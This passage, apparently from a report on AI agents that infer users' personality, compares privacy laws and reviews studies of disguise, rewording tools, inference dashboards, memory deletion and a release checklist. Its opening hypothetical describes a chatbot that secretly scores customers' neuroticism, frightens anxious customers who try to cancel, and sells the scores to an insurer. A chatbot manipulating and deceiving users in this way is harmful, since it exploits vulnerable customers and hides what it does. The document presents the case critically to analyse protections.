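Suppose the phone maker runs the same chatbot in France and California. It tells customers that it is an AI and that the company "personalises your experience", but it secretly scores their neuroticism. It reassures anxious customers about repairs and frightens them if they try to cancel a repair plan. The company sells the scores to an insurer, whose software automatically refuses phone cover to customers with high scores. If customers ask for their data, the company sends them only the transcripts.

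| What the company does | GDPR | EU AI Act | California's privacy law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scores customers secretly | Illegal, because it hides the purpose | Not banned in itself | Illegal if its notice does not list inferences |
| Reassures anxious customers | Legal only with a valid basis and a clear notice | Not banned | Probably legal with a proper notice |
| Frightens customers who want to cancel | Probably illegal, because data use must be fair | Banned only if significant harm is likely and the other conditions hold | Probably needs consent, because customers would not expect it |
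| Sells scores to the insurer | Probably illegal without consent | Possibly banned as social scoring | Legal with notice until the customer opts out |
| Withholds the scores | Illegal | No general right to see them | Illegal |

Clear notice and honest answers to requests for data could change the conclusions about secrecy under the GDPR and California law, but they would not solve the problem of the frightening reply. Privacy laws deal with that reply only indirectly, since they regulate the data behind a message more closely than the message itself. EU consumer law partly covers it by banning aggressive sales practices, including some that exploit a customer's circumstances. That law applies to a frightening reply whether or not the company used a profile to write it.

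The customer's location matters most when a company sells personality scores to an insurer. In France the company has to justify the sale beforehand, while in California the customer has to find out about the sale and opt out to stop it. A customer who has seen only "we personalise your experience" has no reason to look for the opt-out link. A company that wants one procedure for both places should ask for consent before it calculates any score, because a customer who opts out later cannot take back a score the insurer has already used.

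## Limiting the profile and giving users control

Customers who suspect that an agent is scoring their personality can try to mislead it by writing differently, without help from the company or a regulator. In *How to Trick AI* (2020), Völkel, Häuslschmid and colleagues tested how well this works.

### Disguising one's own personality

The researchers recruited 21 people aged 20 to 28 through university mailing lists. Each chatted with Juji, a commercial chatbot that scores the Big Five personality traits from 0 to 100. Participants first chatted naturally about a smartphone problem, a holiday booking and a new backpack, and saw the resulting profile. Then they discussed the same topics again and tried to make the second profile as different as possible, with a €50 prize for the largest difference.

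In interviews, participants named 41 cues and strategies. On average, each person suggested ten and used five. Most changed how much they wrote. Others varied their punctuation, wrote the opposite of what they had said before or pretended to be someone else. Twelve people thought the bot might be timing their replies, but it analysed only their language.

The average change in score ranged from 7.6 points for openness to 9.5 for agreeableness on a 100-point scale. These changes are large relative to how little the bot's scores varied between participants. It rated everybody high on extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism and low on openness and conscientiousness. If its scores follow a bell curve, two participants picked at random would differ by only about 8 to 12 points on each trait. For conscientiousness and extraversion, the second chat changed a person's score as much as swapping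 it for another participant's would have.

Some or all of this change may be noise. The study had no control group that chatted twice without disguise, so we don't know how much the scores would have changed anyway. The original scores had no significant correlation with the BFI-2, although a study of 21 people can reliably detect only correlations of about .6 or more. Many participants also wrote less than the recommended minimum of 1,000 words, and the average was 717 in the first chat and 577 in the second. The study therefore can't show whether people can hide their personality from a bot that measures it well.

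Ten of the 21 participants said disguising themselves was too exhausting for everyday life. Eleven would try it in job interviews or at work, but only three would try it with customer service. Disguise can also worsen the help people get. One participant who was good with smartphones pretended to know little about them, and a real customer who did that might get instructions for a beginner.

### Rewording messages before sending them

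Software could do the disguising instead. Dash and colleagues, who studied ChatGPT's memories, also built a tool called Attribution Shield, which uses a separate LLM to predict what ChatGPT might remember from a user's query. If that memory would be sensitive, the tool warns the user and suggests how to ask the same thing without linking it to themselves. For example, it would suggest replacing "I really need to quit smoking cannabis" with "What are some strategies for quitting cannabis?"

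GPT-4o wrote the example rewordings. The researchers then fine-tuned smaller LLMs on about 87 examples from five users, or put ten examples in the instructions.

They report, based on about 36 queries, that over 94% of reworded queries prevent attribution to the user. GPT-4o compared each original query with its rewording and chose the one that attributed less to the user's personal actions. It chose the rewording 94.4% of the time (about 34 of 36) when the fine-tuned LLM wrote it, and every time when the LLM given ten examples wrote it. With so few queries, the true rate for the fine-tuned LLM could plausibly be from about 81% to 99%. Two of the researchers also compared the queries and largely agreed with GPT-4o. They judged that 87% to 91% of the rewordings still got a useful answer.

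A rewording passed this test if it revealed less than the original, even if it still revealed a lot. GPT-4o may also have favoured rewordings in its own style. Nobody tested the tool with live users or checked whether an LLM could still infer traits from the new wording. In the forum-comment study by Wang, Taft and colleagues, ChatGPT's rewrites blocked an inference only half the time.

Rewording a message can remove details the agent needs. For example, a tool might turn the customer's message about the failing phone into "Why does a phone keep switching off at 40%, and how can someone save its photos before a reset?" The new version has no first-person, anxiety or negation words, so the illustrative word-count formula would give a neuroticism score of 2.4 instead of 3.5. But it also leaves out that the customer has already restarted the phone twice, so the agent would probably suggest restarting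 it again. The agent would also have no reason to offer reassurance.

The tool has to read every message, so it should run somewhere the user trusts. The LLMs in the study have 20 to 32 billion parameters and would need at least 10 GB of memory even after heavy compression, which is more than most phones have available. Monteiro and colleagues add that rewording messages cannot fully control inference, because people still have to disclose what the task requires. Most of the protection has to come from the operator.

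### Not inferring at all

The operator prevents the most harm by not inferring personality. The agent then can't adapt to traits that users haven't mentioned, but the evidence that such adaptation benefits users is weak.

Even with this protection, a thief or a new owner can still score old transcripts, and an agent can exploit a customer's stated worry without a score. An operator that chooses this protection should therefore delete transcripts once it no longer needs them, and still test its agent for manipulation.

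### Asking for a preference

An operator that wants to adapt the agent can ask users how they would like it to behave. This works for any trait the operator might otherwise infer, because each adaptation changes something users can judge directly.

| What the agent would change | Trait it might infer | What it can ask |
|---|---|---|
| Length of instructions | Conscientiousness | "A quick answer or every step?" |
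| Amount of reassurance | Neuroticism | "Shall I check in with you after each step?" |
| How often it starts a conversation | Extraversion | "Should I start chats or wait for you?" |
| Range of suggestions | Openness | "Something like your last phone, or something different?" |
| Directness | Agreeableness | "If I disagree with you, shall I say so bluntly?" |

The agent should ask only if the answer would change what it does next, and it should use a sensible default when people don't reply. It should save the answer as the user gave it, with the date, and not convert it into a trait score. For example, it shouldn't record a user as conscientious because they asked for every step during a repair.

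Asking users what they want takes a few seconds and misses needs that nobody thought to ask about. Users may also not know which version they prefer until they have seen both, so a short sample of each can help.

A stated preference can still be misused. A record that a customer wants reassurance could help a salesperson decide which customers to frighten, just as a neuroticism score could. Operators should therefore use a stated preference only for the purpose they gave when they asked for it.

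### Inferring on the user's device and discarding the result

An operator that still wants to infer traits can do it on the user's phone or companion robot. A small model on the device can score the message, choose a style of reply and delete the score when the conversation ends. The Future of Privacy Forum recommends considering on-device processing because it reduces the harm from unauthorised access to data, but warns that this may not be possible if an agent needs to process long conversations or do complex reasoning.

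The agent loses continuity because it has to start a new profile in each conversation, and short texts give the least accurate scores. If a larger LLM on the company's server writes the replies, the company still receives the message and can score it again.

The chosen style can also reveal the trait. Suppose the phone sends the server only the label "reassuring" or "standard" with each chat. A server that keeps ten of these labels has a neuroticism profile, even though no score left the phone. The operator has to delete the labels too, but the agent could still manipulate the user during the conversation.

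### A profile that users can see, correct and delete

If the operator keeps a profile, users should be able to see and change it. Of the 215 inferences that participants rated in Monteiro and colleagues' study, 22 were uncomfortable and inaccurate, and 15 were uncomfortable but accurate. Inaccurate inferences need to be corrected or deleted, but a user may prefer to let the agent keep an accurate one and stop anyone else from using it.

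The system mistook a detail in a job description that one participant had pasted in for a fact about the participant. Another participant complained that it had treated a single request as a habit: "I only asked you one time". A profile should therefore show the message behind each entry, so that the user can see what went wrong, and each entry should have an expiry date.

Monteiro and colleagues also suggest letting users accept or reject a new inference before the agent uses it. This would stop an error before it affects anything, but a user who had to approve every inference might soon click "accept" without reading. The phone maker could ask only about inferences it wants to keep after the chat.

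Users who can see their profile may trust it too much. In a study by Völkel and colleagues, some participants believed the bot's profile over their own view of themselves, even though its scores did not correlate significantly with their questionnaire answers. Designers should state on the profile page how often the scores are wrong and never present them as a diagnosis.

### What ChatGPT's memory controls leave behind

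Deletion can become complicated, as it does in ChatGPT. According to the October 2026 version of OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT*, some users can choose between two versions of memory. The older version keeps a list of separate saved memories. The newer one, called improved memory, continually updates a broader summary. Depending on the user's plan and region, ChatGPT can draw on past chats, files and connected apps such as Gmail.

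Users can read and correct the summary, but it doesn't include everything ChatGPT may use. It can omit details that are less relevant or unsuitable for a summary, and details from sources that ChatGPT doesn't display individually. A list of sources may appear below a reply, but it may also be incomplete. A user who finds nothing about their character in the summary therefore can't conclude that ChatGPT has no such information. These omissions also make the newer version harder to audit than the separate entries that Dash and colleagues counted.

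| What the user does | What changes | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Selects "Don't mention this again" | ChatGPT refers to the information less | The chat, file or email it came from |
| Deletes a saved memory | ChatGPT stops using that memory | Mentions in past chats, and possibly a log for up to 30 days |
| Deletes a chat | The chat goes | Any saved memory that came from it |
| Turns off "Reference chat history" | OpenAI schedules what ChatGPT remembered from chats for deletion within 30 days | The chats themselves and any saved memories |
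| Selects "Delete and turn off memory" | The information in the summary goes, and memory stops | Past chats, which can produce new memories if the user turns memory on again |
| Disconnects an app | ChatGPT loses access to the app | Past chats that used its content |

Suppose ChatGPT has recorded that a user "has a fear of failure". To remove this completely, the user has to delete the saved memory and the chat where it first came up, then check the summary, other chats, archived chats, files and connected apps for it. Few people would think of all these places. An operator could offer one button that finds every copy and shows the user a list before deleting them.

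A temporary chat is simpler because it does not create or update memories. It can still use existing memories unless the user selects "Unpersonalized" before starting. If the user saves the chat, it becomes a regular one. OpenAI can still use context for what it calls limited safety and security purposes in rare, high-risk situations, regardless of these settings.

Even a simple delete button would not convince everyone. In *The Impact of Security and Privacy Controls on Users' Emotional Engagement* (2026), users generally understood deletion but could not check whether it had worked, a problem the study calls the assurance gap. Some had concluded that no control would protect them. A confirmation message does not solve this problem, because the company could display it without deleting anything. An outside auditor who searches the company's systems can provide better evidence.

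Corrections are easier for users to check because they can see whether the agent's behaviour changes. *Verification Without Distrust* (2026) proposes, as a hypothesis to test, that seeing this change may matter more for people's sense of control than the correction itself. After a customer corrects a score, the phone maker could show the old reply next to the new one.

### Dashboards for adjustments that leave no score

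An LLM can adjust to a user without storing anything that the user could correct. *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2024) presents TalkTuner, a dashboard that lets users see and change what the LLM infers about them. Its probes estimate the user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status from the activations of Llama-2-Chat-13B. The estimates appear beside the chat and update as it continues. If the user sets gender to male, for example, the system shifts the activations toward male and regenerates the answer.

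Nineteen people, mostly students and researchers, used the chatbot with and without the dashboard to get advice on an outfit, a trip and an exercise plan. After six turns, the estimates of age, gender and education were right 78% of the time. Over all turns, their accuracy averaged 70% for men and 59% for women.

Participants strongly wanted to see the estimates (6.1 out of 7) and to be able to change them (6.0). Changing the estimates also exposed the chatbot's stereotypes. When one man set his socioeconomic status to low, the chatbot cut his ten-day trip to the Maldives to eight days. In the researchers' own tests, the same setting led the chatbot to claim there were no direct flights to Hawaii. Three participants got more detailed answers after setting their gender to male. Such discoveries often, and rightly, reduced trust in the chatbot.

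Five participants felt uncomfortable seeing what the system had inferred. One pointed out that a poor user might not enjoy having to set their own status to "low". A dashboard showing a user's inferred neuroticism could cause similar discomfort, so users should be able to hide it or switch off the adaptation.

Later research raises doubts about both the display and the controls. The probes were 78% accurate with real users, much lower than on the role-played conversations used to develop them. *How High Is 0.6?* suggests a possible reason. When the simple program that had matched the probes was trained on conversations written by GPT-3.5 and tested on ones written by Llama-2-Chat, its accuracy fell to between 76% and 90%. It had partly learned how GPT-3.5 writes, and the probes may have learned similar cues.

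When Chen and colleagues tested TalkTuner's controls, GPT-4 could match answers to the kind of user they were written for at least 93% of the time. Holmov and colleagues found that a related method switched Llama-3.1-8B's inferences about a user only 21% of the time. Their own method worked far more often but was imprecise, so a user who corrected their income might unknowingly change what the LLM infers about their education. Holmov and colleagues did not test their method with users, and neither study covered the Big Five.

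*Neural Representations as New Modes of Interactivity* (2026) proposes a more detailed display called Latent Mirror. It might show that an LLM has inferred a chronic illness, and show the single mention of a symptom that led to the inference. The user could suppress the inference and compare the replies with and without it. Latent Mirror has not been tested.

All these methods require access to the LLM's activations, which a company that rents a closed LLM usually doesn't have. The phone maker could instead let customers request a second reply based only on the technical facts. If the two replies give different advice, the customer has found a problem, even without knowing which attribute caused it.

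### Restricting and auditing the profile

The weakest protection is to keep the profile and limit what the operator may do with it. The operator can store scores separately, let only the software that writes repair advice read them, and record every access. Sales staff and advertisers would then have no access to the scores. The Future of Privacy Forum suggests different default settings for different kinds of data, users and topics. It also suggests internal limits on who may receive a profile, including law enforcement.

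An operator that can't use the profile to sell or advertise loses income, but users would probably welcome the restriction, given how Monteiro and colleagues' participants felt about advertisers. If the operator wants to share a profile, it should tell the user who will receive it and why, and ask for approval each time. An agent that contacts many outside services would soon ask too often, which is a reason not to give those services the profile at all.

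Someone can still steal a restricted profile, and a new owner or manager can change the restrictions. An audit finds misuse only after it has happened and can miss problems inside a supplier's system. The Forum notes that companies struggle to get the information they need from chatbot vendors, so the operator should secure a right to it before signing the contract.

### A checklist before release

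The operator should set the stopping conditions before seeing any results, because a team that has already built a profile will be tempted to explain away a bad result. The checks in the table are for profiles whose legal basis lawyers have already confirmed.

| What to check | Evidence | Do not release if |
|---|---|---|
| Need | A randomised comparison of the profile, one direct question and the best standard reply | The question or the standard reply works as well |
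| Accuracy | Questionnaires from the operator's own users after ordinary conversations | The correlation is not clearly above zero, or is too weak for the planned use |
| Stability | Scores from two conversations with the same person, weeks apart | The scores mostly reflect what happened that day |
| Fairness | Errors, solved problems and repeat contacts for each group of users | Any group gets worse service than it would without the profile |
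| Consent | Users explain in their own words what the agent infers and why | Many cannot, or people who refuse get slower or poorer help |
| Data flows | A test user's data, traced through every system and supplier | The scores reach anyone the notice does not name |
| Correction | Replies before and after a tester corrects a score, including in a new conversation | The replies ignore the correction, or the old score comes back |
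| Deletion | A search of databases, logs, notes and backups after the promised date | Any copy remains |
| Manipulation | Sales to people who need the product and people who don't, with their own scores and with someone else's | The profile increases sales to people who gain nothing |
| Shutdown | A rehearsal in which staff delete every profile and keep the agent running | The agent cannot work without the profiles |

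Someone whose pay does not depend on sales should have the authority to stop the release. The operator should repeat the accuracy, fairness and manipulation checks whenever the LLM's provider updates the model, and every check on the list whenever a department wants to use the scores for a new purpose. If a check fails after release, the operator should return to the standard reply the same day and delete the scores, as it did in the shutdown rehearsal.
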